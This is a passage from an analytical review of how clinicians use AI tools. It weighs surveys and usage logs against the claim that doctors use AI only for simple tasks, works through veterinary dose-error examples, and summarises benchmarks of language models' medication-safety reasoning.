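Clinical decisions still come last, but they trail letters and notes by only six or seven points in current use, a much smaller gap. Checking drug interactions, the task closest to the standard example of looking up a dose, comes first. Some of that use may not involve chatbots, because prescribing software has warned about interactions for decades and some clinicians may count it as AI.

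The last column is the best evidence for the paradox in any of these surveys. It shows that 36% of clinicians neither used AI for clinical decisions nor wanted to, against about 11% for drug interactions. Even if everyone in the smaller group was also in the larger one, about a quarter of clinicians would still accept AI for interactions and not for decisions. But nurses make up half of the weighted sample, and many of them don't make these clinical decisions, so some of the 36% may have found the task irrelevant. Also, the other 64% either used AI for clinical decisions or wanted to, so most clinicians did not reject it.

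Use also ranged from 71% of respondents in China to 36% in the United States and 34% in the United Kingdom. The American figure is lower than the 48% that the American Medical Association found among doctors a year earlier, probably partly because this survey included nurses. The association also showed its respondents a list of uses, which may have reminded them of tools they had forgotten.

Elsevier's next survey ran from the end of 2025 into early 2026. Knowledgespeak's *Elsevier report highlights nurse exclusion in clinical AI adoption* gives the sample as 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), the publisher's summary, reports that 49% used AI for work, only one percentage point more than in 2025. It doesn't update the most relevant result of the 2025 survey, the 16% figure for clinical decisions.

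In the nurses' edition of *Clinician of the Future 2026*, 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses used AI for work, but nurses trusted it more. This may be because they have seen fewer of its mistakes or because they ask it easier questions.

### British general practitioners

In Britain, Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University and colleagues have surveyed general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) every year since 2024. They use the professional network Doctors.net.uk, whose monthly survey closes after about 1,000 responses. Each GP gets a £7.50 shopping voucher. These are convenience samples, and the respondents are probably more comfortable online than the average GP, but the method has stayed almost the same, which makes the years easier to compare.

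The first survey is in *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease, Locher and colleagues, 2024), the second in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025), and the third in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026). All three included questions about differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

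| | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs surveyed | 1,006 | 1,005 | 1,004 |
| Had used generative AI in practice | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| *Of users:* notes after appointments | 29% | 35% | 30% |
| *Of users:* differential diagnosis | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| *Of users:* treatment options | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| *Of all GPs:* differential diagnosis | about 6% | 7% | 14% |

The share of GPs who had used AI doubled between 2025 and 2026. Among those users, the share who asked for a differential diagnosis hardly changed in three years. The share of all GPs who had used AI for diagnosis therefore also doubled in a year, from 7% to 14%. If GPs were refusing to use AI for important clinical questions, the share among users should have fallen as new users joined.

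The 2024 column is the least reliable because the team added the question about tasks after the first 200 responses, and only 160 of the 205 users saw it. In all three years, the main question was whether GPs had *ever* used these tools, so, like the survey of Chinese vets, it doesn't separate occasional users from daily ones.

The size of the gap depends on which paperwork is compared with diagnosis. In 2026, 51% of users had written letters with AI, 23 percentage points more than had asked it for a differential diagnosis. For notes written after a consultation, the difference was two points. The 2025 questionnaire didn't list letters, and only 11 GPs wrote them in under "other". When the 2026 questionnaire listed them, 268 GPs ticked them, making them the most popular use. Similarly, 44 GPs wrote in Heidi Health, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, in 2025, and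 242 ticked it in 2026, when it was listed. Some of the growth is real, but listing more administrative uses also makes AI look more like an administrative tool.

#### Who asks for a diagnosis

Among GPs who used AI, 47% of locums (temporary doctors who fill in at different practices) had used it for differential diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners, who own a share of their practice. Partners were more likely to have used it for letters, at 56% compared with 39% of locums. Blease and colleagues attribute such differences partly to working conditions. A locum can't choose the practice's software and may not know the other doctors there, so a chatbot on a phone may be the easiest second opinion to get. Li and Lai explained the behaviour of Chinese vets in much the same way. The comparison between locums and partners includes only 66 locums and doesn't adjust for age.

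If locums and partners differ because of their circumstances, then a national average is weak evidence of what any one doctor thinks of AI. A partner may use AI for letters because the practice has a program for writing them, and may never have considered asking AI for a diagnosis.

In the 2025 survey, 611 GPs also left written comments, which Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues sorted into themes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*. Two of these themes match the paradox, with GPs expecting AI to help with documentation but questioning its clinical judgement. However, 438 of the 611 (72%) had never used generative AI in practice. Much of the distrust therefore came from non-users, so it isn't evidence that the same doctors use AI for simple tasks and distrust it for high-stakes decisions. Some users distrusted it too, including a GP who called it "Dangerous in reality".

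A larger survey allows a direct comparison of users and non-users. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, added questions about AI to the college's 2025 survey of GPs. The college's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) reports that 2,108 practising GPs answered them. Because the survey covered general practice as a whole, interest in AI was less likely to affect who took part.

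The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that 28% of the GPs surveyed used AI tools in their clinical practice. Of the 597 who named their tasks, 57% used them for documentation and note-taking, 45% for professional development, 44% for administration and 28% for help with clinical decisions. The 29-point gap between documentation and clinical decisions was much larger than in the 2025 survey by Blease and colleagues. The trust's focus groups suggested that GPs were also testing AI for clinical decisions, which they might easily leave out when asked what they "use" it for.

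Among GPs who didn't use AI, 83% were worried that it would lead to clinical errors, compared with about 70% of those who did use it. About one GP in five both used AI and had this worry. That isn't enough to show the adoption paradox, because the question was about AI in general practice as a whole, and a GP who uses it for notes may be worried about errors in the notes.

### Percentages of whom?

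The share of doctors using AI for diagnosis was about ten points higher in the 2026 American survey than in the 2025 British one, although the American survey took place a year later. In the American survey, 17% of all respondents used AI for assistive diagnosis. In the British survey, about 7% of all GPs (67 of 1,005) used it for differential diagnosis. The British figure is reported as 27% because it is a share of the 249 GPs who used AI.

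The next table shows each survey's results as a share of all respondents and as a share of those who use AI. For the American Medical Association and Elsevier, the share of users is the share of all respondents divided by the total share who use AI. For the others, the share of all respondents is the share of users multiplied by the total share who use AI.

| Survey | Use AI at all | Users who use it for diagnosis or decisions | Share of everyone surveyed |
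|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, 2024 | 48% | 25% | 12% |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | 72% | 24% | 17% |
| *Elsevier's Clinician of the Future 2025 survey* | 48% | 33% | 16% |
| Blease and colleagues, Britain, 2024 | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Blease and colleagues, Britain, 2025 | 25% | 27% | 7% |
| Nuffield Trust, Britain, 2025 | 28% | 28% | 8% |
| Blease and colleagues, Britain, 2026 | 52% | 28% | 14% |

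The middle column is surprisingly stable, at between 24% and 33% in the American, British and worldwide surveys. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the surveys asked about four different things: "assistive diagnosis", "differential diagnosis", "clinical decisions" and help with clinical decision-making. Within each series, however, both the wording and the share stayed nearly constant. In early 2026, British GPs (14%) and American doctors (17%) were also close on the common base.

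Among American doctors who use AI, the share who use it for research summaries rose from about 27% in 2024 to 54% in 2026, while the share who use it for diagnosis stayed at about a quarter. The gap grew because more of them found AI useful for summaries, not because they backed away from using it for diagnosis. The paradox also assumes that the other three-quarters avoid using AI for diagnosis because they distrust it, but none of these surveys asked them whether that was the reason.

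### Merged answers and interested sponsors

Some surveys combine tasks that the paradox contrasts. In Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey, *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 41% of doctors used AI for "diagnosis support or checking drug interactions", a single answer option, so the figure doesn't show how many used it for each task. Nurses had a separate option for drug interactions, which 37% chose, so the company could have separated the two tasks for doctors as well.

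In Elsevier's 2025 figures, 30% used AI for interactions and 16% for decisions, so between 30% and 46% did at least one, depending on the overlap. The combined answer of 41% falls within that range, and could therefore reflect a sizeable gap between the two tasks or none.

*How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows* (Evans, 2025), an article on Elsevier's website, reports that 89% of clinicians use AI to identify drug interactions or would like to. This figure also combines two groups, the 30% who did and the 59% who wanted to, so it is easy to mistake for current use.

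Several of the sponsors sell products that compete with general-purpose models. Elsevier sells ClinicalKey AI, which answers clinical questions from its own books and journals. Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult while treating patients, and is adding AI to it. The finding that clinicians use ChatGPT but don't trust it is good publicity for products that cite medical sources. In Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds*, an Elsevier executive argues for tools based on peer-reviewed research over "unverified information pulled from the internet".

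The survey with the most direct wording about trust is epocrates' *Survey* (2026), whose full title says that clinicians use AI but do not trust it. The company, which makes a clinical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians, about 70% of whom used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem for 82% of all respondents and 89% of users. Yet 44% used AI to support clinical decisions, for example to check guidelines or suggest possible diagnoses. If that is a share of users, as the neighbouring figures are, then at least 33% of users both named lack of trust as a problem and used AI for clinical decisions.

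Those clinicians use AI for the important task too, even though they distrust it, which the paradox doesn't predict. The epocrates article describes them treating AI like an intern whose work they check. But "lack of trust" could also mean that patients or colleagues don't trust AI, and it's unclear from the published summary which respondents meant.

Commercial interest doesn't make these figures wrong. The university researchers behind the British surveys have no such product to sell, and the share of users in their surveys who ask about diagnosis is close to the share in Elsevier's. The Nuffield Trust is independent, but the health technology company Optum UK helped to pay for its focus groups and report. The American Medical Association represents doctors, whose interests show, for example, in the high priority its respondents gave to clear rules on liability. Sponsors with a stake in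 the results probably influence the choice of questions and headline findings more than the answers.

### Do clinicians change tools?

If doctors distrust general-purpose models in particular, they might turn to clinical-specific tools for important questions. Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026* survey found signs of this. Among clinicians who use AI for work, 34% used clinical-specific tools frequently or always, up from 22% in 2025. As a share of all clinicians, that is a rise from about 11% to 17%. Still, 56% of AI users used general-purpose tools frequently or always.

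Doctors also used the two kinds of tool for different purposes. Fierce Healthcare reports that they used general-purpose tools more for medical research and professional education, and clinical-specific tools primarily for clinical decisions and second opinions on complex cases. This fits the paradox, except that doctors do ask AI about difficult cases, mainly using clinical-specific tools. The finding comes from a company with a clinical tool to sell, but it deserves attention because a survey that asked only about "AI" would miss this difference.

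Most clinicians seem to add a second AI tool without giving up the first. Among the AI users Elsevier surveyed in 2025, 97% had tried a general-purpose tool and 76% a clinical-specific one, so at least 73% had tried both.

*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, 2026) surveyed the doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after inpatients at one large American teaching hospital, and found a strong preference for a clinical tool. Of 70 people, 54 replied, a much higher response rate than most surveys of this kind get. Two-thirds (36) used AI in their clinical work. OpenEvidence was the most-used tool for 28 people (51.9% of all 54), compared with four for ChatGPT (7.4%), two for ClinicalKey AI, and one each for Copilot and Gemini.

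With a clinical tool as the usual choice, the gap between tasks almost disappears:

| Task | Use AI for it, of 36 users | Use it for more than a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous questions, such as rare side effects | 32 | 20 |
| Differential diagnosis | 31 | 11 |
| Choosing tests or treatment | 31 | 11 |
| Confirming a suspected diagnosis | 26 | 9 |
| Materials for educating patients | 16 | 7 |

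Nearly everyone who used AI for side effects also used it for diagnosis and treatment. Writing materials for patients, which most people would call a simple task, was the least common use. Hospitalists did ask miscellaneous questions more often than questions about diagnoses, as the last column shows. But the frequencies are hard to interpret, because the survey didn't specify whether "25% of the time" meant a quarter of all patients or a quarter of the patients for whom the task arose. A doctor who consulted AI about every puzzling case could still have answered "rarely" if she had few of them.

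Bagla suggests that clinicians may prefer OpenEvidence because they expect a medical tool to be more accurate, can follow its citations to the original studies, and worry about patient privacy with ChatGPT. The survey didn't ask users for their reasons, or whether they had used ChatGPT first and given up on it. It asked only which tool they used most, so some of the 28 may use ChatGPT for other things. Colleagues at one hospital may also have recommended the same app to each other, and OpenEvidence is free for American clinicians. The most common reason for using no AI, given by 14 of the 18 non-users, was a preference for other resources, such as the research database PubMed. Seven cited concerns about accuracy.

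Privacy concerns can lead doctors to switch tools even if they trust ChatGPT's answers. In the American Medical Association survey, 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution didn't provide, compared with 42% for tools that it did.

The availability of clinical tools also seems to affect which AI doctors use. OpenEvidence markets itself to clinicians in the United States, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the Elsevier survey found the highest use of clinical-specific tools in North America. Of the British GPs who used generative AI in 2026, 67% used ChatGPT and 28% had asked an AI tool for a differential diagnosis. Many of that 28% probably asked ChatGPT, since the next most popular tool, Heidi Health, mainly writes notes. Doctors may prefer a good clinical tool for difficult questions when one is free, but a substantial minority seem willing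 to ask a general-purpose model when none is.

It is also getting harder to tell which kind of tool a doctor is using. Vennare (2026), in a health industry newsletter, reports that OpenAI now offers clinicians a free product that competes with OpenEvidence. A doctor who uses OpenAI's product for a diagnosis could reasonably report in a survey that she uses either ChatGPT or a clinical tool.

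## What clinicians ask AI tools, according to usage records

Usage records from companies and hospitals that run AI tools show that clinicians have used general-purpose models mostly for writing, translation and research. They use clinical-specific tools mostly to decide how to treat patients, and on the largest of these tools doctors ask about diagnosis as often as they look up drug information. The adoption paradox fits the records from general-purpose models better than those from clinical-specific tools, although clinicians rarely asked general-purpose models about drugs.

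### General-purpose models

Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, analysed 106,942 queries that 989 users in China typed between 29 August 2023 and 16 April 2024. The users accessed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, through a website run by a company in Xiamen. The company recruited them from Dingxiangyuan, a large online community for Chinese doctors, and gave them free access. Most had few other ways to reach leading models, so the researchers believe that the logs capture most of their AI use, which few other records can do.

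Qiu and colleagues call all the users physicians, but 45.9% were younger than 25. A Chinese medical degree usually takes five years, so many of these younger users were probably students or trainees. Another 18% worked in neither clinical nor medical technology departments.

The researchers sorted the queries into 15 topics with a classifier based on GPT-4 and a set of rules, then combined the topics into four groups.

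| Group | Share of queries | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | 60.2% | Writing and editing 23.1%, translation 18.5%, data analysis and software 16.3%, experimental design 2.3% |
| Unrelated to health care | 25.5% | Mostly writing and informal chat, such as recipes and greetings |
| Clinical practice | 12.2% | Basic medical science 6.8%, clinical medicine 3.7%, medication information 0.9%, surgical techniques 0.8% |
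| Administration | 2.1% | Public education 1.1%, hospital governance 0.9% |

More than half of the queries in the clinical group were about basic science. The paper's example is a question about how iron metabolism relates to a form of cell death, which has little to do with a particular patient. Without basic science, about 5.4% of the queries concerned clinical practice.

The usage records support the idea that doctors kept general-purpose models away from clinical work, but they contain few dose lookups, the standard example of the paradox. Only 1,007 queries concerned medication, compared with 3,910 on clinical medicine, a category the paper illustrates with a question about how to tell two rare birth defects apart. If doctors had been using the models for quick drug questions and avoiding diagnosis, medication queries should have outnumbered those on clinical medicine.

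Qiu and colleagues see a "seeming reluctance" to ask clinical questions and suggest three reasons for it, only the last of which concerns the quality of the answers. Doctors may not want to give patients' information to an outside company, typing in a full medical history takes a long time, and the models of that period performed poorly when patients had several conditions at once.

Circumstances affected what clinicians asked. On phones, 26.4% of queries were clinical, compared with 10.7% on computers, probably because doctors use their phones on the ward and computers when writing papers. The averages imply that only about a tenth of queries came from phones. If the website had been easier to use on a phone, the overall clinical share might have been higher without any change in trust.

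Clinical questions also made up a larger share of younger users' queries, 14.6% among those aged 25 or under and 10.3% among those over 40. Research made up the largest share of queries in the over-40 group (66.4%), so students writing theses can't be the whole reason that research dominates. In a regression, sex, age, department and device together explained only about 3% of the variation in whether a query was clinical.

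Qiu and colleagues also found that the health-related share of queries rose from about 60% to 78% over the first 15% of each user's queries and then levelled off. They interpret this as growing trust, but the novelty may equally have worn off, as people stopped asking for poems and started using the tool for work. Most of the health-related queries were about research, so the trend is weak evidence about trust in clinical answers.

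A second record from the same period comes from an academic medical centre that gave its staff a secure version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare* covers 25,173 interactions by 3,913 users between December 2023 and May 2024, sorted by task using GPT-4o-mini. Professional writing was the largest category, at 23.9% of interactions. Another 12.5% were for learning about medicine, 9.7% for other writing help and 8.7% for research. The record is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's and users averaged only about one interaction a month.

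Clinical decision support was uncommon in this record, but so was some of the simplest paperwork. Note-taking made up 1.3% of interactions, and billing and coding made up 0.35%. These small shares probably don't reflect distrust, since staff are unlikely to trust AI less with billing codes than with medical knowledge. The paper's explanation is that the tool didn't fit into staff routines. Writing a note in a separate chat window means copying everything in and out of the patient's record.

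*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that removed this obstacle. The hospital installed Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, on its own computers and connected it to its patient records, internal documents and the medical literature. In a pilot with 28 doctors, summarising, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of interactions. The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months, still mostly to find information and write documents.

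Clinicians still used the model mainly for clerical work, even though two of the reasons Qiu and colleagues suggest for this, privacy and the effort of typing in a history, hardly apply here. This is some of the better evidence for the paradox. But the hospital built the assistant to save time on reading files and writing notes, so clinicians were using it as intended. Summarising a long record is also not a low-stakes task, even if it looks clerical.

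Clinicians ask general-purpose models more medical questions when a website invites them to. In *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians compared answers from different models, a third of the queries concerned medical knowledge and evidence. Others asked for documentation templates or help explaining types of headache to patients. Clinicians comparing models may ask questions they wouldn't ask at work, so this mix may not reflect daily practice.

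### Clinical-specific tools

The OpenEvidence study, which Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA in October 2026, is by far the largest of these records. *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an article on the Austrian medical news site Gesund.at, reports that the researchers sorted 38.8 million of the study's 271 million queries by purpose and found that treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of doctors' queries, drug information for 14.1% and diagnosis for 13.9%.

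Doctors ask this tool about drugs and diagnosis almost equally often. Those who used it in a given month asked 37.1 questions on average. If each doctor's questions followed the overall shares, about twelve were on treatment, five on drugs and five on diagnosis. These figures suggest that doctors use the tool for help with diagnosis as well as for simple tasks like looking up doses.

According to Harvard Medical School, 51.9% of the queries were related to clinical decision-making. The three shares above add up to 61.1%, so the researchers must have counted at least some of the drug questions as something else. A doctor who asks whether two drugs interact is usually deciding whether to prescribe one of them, so the true share may be higher.

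Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a short essay by Azra Bihorac, reports that clinicians also asked many questions outside their own field, from 35% to 88% depending on the specialty. The 88% figure is for emergency medicine and probably overstates how many questions were unfamiliar, because emergency doctors treat heart attacks every day, but a question about one presumably counts as cardiology. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) offers more convincing evidence, describing 70% of surgeons' queries as nonsurgical. A surgeon who needs to manage a patient's diabetes before an operation may not know the subject well, and will have more trouble spotting a wrong answer. If clinicians used AI only where they could easily check it, they would mostly ask about their own specialty.

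Usage records from AskTrip, which belongs to the medical search engine Trip Database, show a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. The company looked at the first 10,000 questions, which took just over six months to arrive. Between a third and a half concerned treatment and management, a category that includes choosing drugs and doses. Questions about diagnosis typically made up less than 10%, and questions about prognosis (how an illness is likely to develop) were rarer still. Trip Database concludes that people mainly use AskTrip when they are deciding what to do.

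These figures are rough, and Trip Database doesn't explain how it sorted the questions. AskTrip's users also include librarians, and professions differ in what they ask. Doctors asked overwhelmingly about treatment, while pharmacists asked mostly about medications, including doses, interactions and safety. A tool with many pharmacists among its users will therefore get many dose questions, whatever its doctors think of AI.

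Clinicians seem to ask a third clinical tool far more questions about diagnosis. In an article on KevinMD, a website that publishes essays by doctors, the physician executive Neha Pathak describes an analysis of AI sessions on a medical reference tool open to more than 13 million providers worldwide. About 40% of searches were about diagnoses and 18% were for overviews of conditions. Treatment, medication and dosing together came next.

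Pathak's 40% figure for "information about diagnoses" would be the strongest evidence in these records against the claim that clinicians use AI only for simple tasks, but it deserves the least weight. Pathak doesn't name the tool or the researchers, give dates, or explain how the researchers sorted the sessions. The category is also ambiguous. It could mean working out what is wrong with a patient, or reading about a disease the doctor has already identified, as people have always done with medical reference works.

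### Why the tools draw different questions

| Tool | Queries | Period | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a Chinese website (Qiu and colleagues) | 106,942 | August 2023 to April 2024 | Medical research 60.2%, clinical practice 12.2% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a medical centre (*Real-World Usage Patterns of Large Language Models in Healthcare*) | 25,173 | December 2023 to May 2024 | Professional communication 23.9%, medical knowledge 12.5% |
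| Qwen3 in a hospital's records (Yuksel) | 14,910 conversations | Five months | Finding information and documentation |
| OpenEvidence (Gesund.at) | 38.8 million sorted | January 2024 to June 2026 | Treatment 33.1%, drug information 14.1%, diagnosis 13.9% |
| AskTrip (Trip Database) | 10,000 | First six months | Treatment a third to a half, diagnosis under 10% |
| Unnamed reference tool (KevinMD) | Sample of millions of sessions | Not given | Diagnosis about 40%, overviews of conditions 18% |

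The percentages in the table would differ between clinical-specific tools and general-purpose models even if doctors trusted both equally. Clinicians may still, to some extent, trust clinical-specific tools for patient care and general-purpose models only for writing.

If a doctor asks ChatGPT five clinical questions in a month and has it translate or edit 95 passages of a research paper, 5% of her ChatGPT use is clinical. If she asks five equally difficult questions of OpenEvidence, which few people would use to translate a paper, 100% of her use there is clinical. A general-purpose model will nearly always show a smaller clinical share than a medical one because it can do many other things.

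Survey figures look so different from usage records because surveys count people instead of queries. The same doctor would tick both "translation" and "clinical questions" on a questionnaire. In the British surveys, over a quarter of the family doctors who used AI had asked it for a list of possible diagnoses, but such requests could still be a tiny share of all queries.

The logs also cover different periods. Two of the three general-purpose logs in the table end by May 2024, when doctors had access to much weaker models. OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, so most of its queries came after those logs ended. Clinicians might ask ChatGPT quite different questions now.

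In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview-based study of German trainees in general practice, participants most often reported using AI to suggest possible diagnoses, especially in ambiguous cases. Questions about medication, including doses, were also common. The trainees mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference work. They mentioned OpenEvidence, which according to Gesund.at withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, only occasionally. These are a small group's recollections, but they show that some doctors do take difficult diagnostic questions to a general-purpose model.

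Diagnostic questions make up a smaller share than treatment questions on OpenEvidence and AskTrip, but a patient with diabetes is diagnosed once and needs treatment decisions for decades. To find out whether doctors avoid AI for diagnosis, one would have to compare the number of diagnostic questions they asked with the number of difficult diagnoses they faced, and no AI company has the second number.

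The records therefore weaken the claim that clinicians use AI only for simple tasks, at least where they have a medical AI tool. They support a narrower claim about general-purpose models, which clinicians in 2023 and 2024 used mostly for work that didn't involve patients. To start finding out whether distrust was the reason, researchers would need a record of the same doctors' queries to both kinds of tool.

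### What a query cannot show

The wording of a question often doesn't reveal its stakes. In the Chinese record, one user asked whether pregnant women can take azithromycin, an antibiotic. The user may have been treating a pregnant patient or revising for an exam. The model replied that the drug should be taken only under a doctor's guidance, as if a patient had asked.

Patel and colleagues' figure for clinical decisions has the same weakness, because a language model had to infer each query's purpose. An editorial published with the study, quoted by Common Sense Family Doctor, points out that the data don't separate use during a consultation from preparation beforehand or general education.

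Logs also omit the questions that doctors never ask. Around 2000, John Ely and colleagues watched 103 American family doctors at work and noted 1,101 questions that came up during patient care. The doctors looked for answers to only 399 of them and consulted a computer ten times. In a 2022 study that Common Sense Family Doctor also describes, online resources could answer 93% of generalists' questions, but nearly a third took more than five minutes to answer. A chatbot that answers in seconds makes it worth asking questions that doctors used to drop. Some of the growth in queries may reflect that convenience more than greater trust.

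Usage logs don't normally record whether the doctor checked the answer. About 90% of OpenEvidence users return from one month to the next, according to the French summary *OpenEvidence*, but that doesn't necessarily mean they trust it, since people also return to search engines they only half believe. The same summary repeats the JAMA editorial's warning that a citation doesn't guarantee that the tool has interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. The company could roughly measure checking by counting how often users open the cited papers. Nonalgorithmic argues that researchers should measure how often clinicians verify answers and whether they keep doing so as their trust grows.

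This gap matters more for treatment than for diagnosis. Most published evaluations of these tools test diagnosis or exam questions, as *OpenEvidence* notes, so the tools' reliability on the questions doctors ask most is largely unknown. The JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to OpenEvidence.

Finally, a query doesn't show whether the answer changed anything. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung and has already ordered the scan may still ask an AI tool what else could cause sudden breathlessness. Her question would appear in the log as one about diagnosis, although she had already made her decision. At the hospital that Bagla surveyed, most of the clinicians who used AI had asked it to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected.

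A small 2025 study, summarised by Common Sense Family Doctor, suggests that such confirmation is common. Reviewers rated OpenEvidence's recommendations for five primary care patients highly, but found that they generally reinforced the doctors' plans instead of changing them. This was a weak test, since the patients had common conditions, such as high blood pressure and depression, that doctors seldom need help with.

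Simple questions can also affect a patient's treatment. A doctor who looks up a side effect may discover that a drug is causing her patient's symptoms and stop it. Researchers who only count queries would record this as using AI for a simple task. They could detect the effect on treatment by linking queries to prescriptions and test orders, or by deliberately giving doctors wrong answers and observing what they do.

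## Whether looking up a dose with AI is a low-stakes task

Looking up a dose is quick but often high-stakes, because a wrong dose can blind a cat or kill a child. Li and Lai later argue that vets are willing to give dose calculations to AI because they can check the formula, but calculation is only part of looking up a dose.

### Three steps in one answer

To work out a dose, a clinician has to look up the amount per kilogram of body weight, multiply it by the patient's weight, and check whether anything about the patient, such as species, age, kidney function or other drugs, changes the answer. A chatbot usually does all of this in one reply that ends with a dose in milligrams.

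One example is Baytril, a brand of the antibiotic enrofloxacin for dogs and cats. The official American label, Elanco's *Baytril (enrofloxacin) Taste Tabs* (2025), lists tablets of 22.7, 68 and 136 mg. The product sheet on the retailer SmartPak's site limits cats to 5 mg per kilogram a day because the drug has, in rare cases, damaged cats' retinas. According to the British data sheet in the NOAH Compendium, cats that get more than the recommended dose can go blind. Dogs can have more, and the copy of the label at EntirelyPets Pharmacy describes dogs that received 10 mg per kilogram a day.

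A ten-pound (4.54 kg) cat can therefore have at most 22.7 mg a day, which is exactly one tablet of the smallest size. The table shows what happens when something goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Calculation | Daily dose | 22.7 mg tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.54 × 5 | 22.7 mg | 1 |
| The chatbot uses a dog's dose | 4.54 × 10 | 45.4 mg | 2 |
| Someone enters pounds as kilograms | 10 × 5 | 50 mg | about 2 |
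| The decimal point slips in the dose per kilogram | 4.54 × 50 | 227 mg | 10 |

A vet who repeats the multiplication will find it correct in every row. To catch the dog's dose or the slipped decimal point, she has to know or look up the right figure for cats, and to catch the third mistake she has to check the weight. The tenfold error is the worst, but with tablets it is also the easiest to notice, since nobody gives a cat ten at once, whereas two look normal. It is harder to see with an injection, because 0.1 ml and 1 ml both fit in an ordinary syringe.

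The correct dose can also change. The FDA's *Freedom of Information Summary* (2001) records that the cat dose on the Baytril label was revised after reports of retinal damage. A language model learns from old text as well as new, so it could give an outdated dose.

Differences between species can be much larger than the twofold one in the Baytril example. NABP's *What Every Pharmacist Should Know About Prescriptions for Animals* (2026), a webinar from the association of American pharmacy boards, warns pharmacists not to work out animal doses from human ones. Dogs need 22 micrograms of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine per kilogram twice a day, while people need 1.6 micrograms per kilogram once a day. The webinar describes the dog's dose as 14 times higher, but that compares single doses, and the daily amount is more than 27 times higher. A chatbot that used the human figure would leave the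 dog almost untreated, even if it did the arithmetic correctly.

The exceptions are the hardest part to check, because the clinician has to know to look for them. The British data sheet for Baytril rules the drug out for dogs under a year old, since it can damage growing cartilage. If a vet treating a six-month-old puppy types only "dog, 12 kg", the vet may get the correct adult dose and multiply it correctly without seeing anything wrong in the reply.

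Li and Lai's "formula" could include the dose per kilogram, which a vet can look up in a minute. But if she looks it up herself, the chatbot saves her only a multiplication. The less trained vets whom Li and Lai worry about are also the least likely to notice a dose that is too high for a cat.

### How often models get drug questions wrong

Recent tests show that general-purpose models know many standard drug rules but often fail to apply them to a particular patient. The best evidence is *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 models on 467 questions written from official guidance, such as lists of drugs that are risky for older people, children or pregnant women. In 284 questions, the patient's details were fixed and the model had to pick the right recommendation. In the other 183, the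 researchers changed a detail such as age, pregnancy or kidney function to test whether the model would notice that a rule now applied or no longer did.

Every model did worse on the changed cases than on the fixed ones, and the average score fell from 63.6% to 45.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, fell from 87.7% to 69.9%, GPT-5 from 83.5% to 63.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.6% to 48.1%. Hou and colleagues also looked at 89 pairs of questions that differed in the changed detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of the pairs, and the average across models was 20.0%.

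A model had to select exactly the right set of options to be marked correct, so some of these errors may be small. Many were also errors of caution. Models often repeated a familiar warning that no longer applied, even when their explanations mentioned the changed detail. GPT-5.2 was right on 42.6% of the questions where it should have dropped a warning and 63.4% of those where it should have added one. An unnecessary warning can keep a patient from getting a useful drug, but a missing one is usually worse, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong on about a quarter of the questions that called for a new warning.

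Two other tests had similar results. In *RxSafeBench* (2025), a set of 2,443 simulated consultations, models struggled to avoid unsuitable drugs and dangerous combinations, particularly when the conversation only implied the risk. *RxEval* (2026) tested 16 models on choosing the drug, dose and route for hospital patients from detailed patient records, and even the leading models overlooked things and made reasoning errors.

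#### Giving the model the label

If models failed only because they didn't know the dose, giving them the label would fix the problem. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 230 questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen. Most came from Reddit users asking whether they could take more. The correct answer was yes, no, or that the question left out essential information. The dose limits came from American product labels.

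The eight models answered 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels prohibit. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total matched the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but no single dose should exceed 1,000 mg.

Giving the models a sheet of facts from the drug label made them more accurate but did not reduce how often they approved prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 67.0%, but it still approved 14.9% of prohibited doses, the same share as before. GPT-5.4-mini became slightly more accurate but approved more prohibited doses, 28.9% compared with 22.8%. A checklist of things to consider cut GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals to zero, but its accuracy fell to 30.9%, mostly because it now wrongly flagged information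 as missing.

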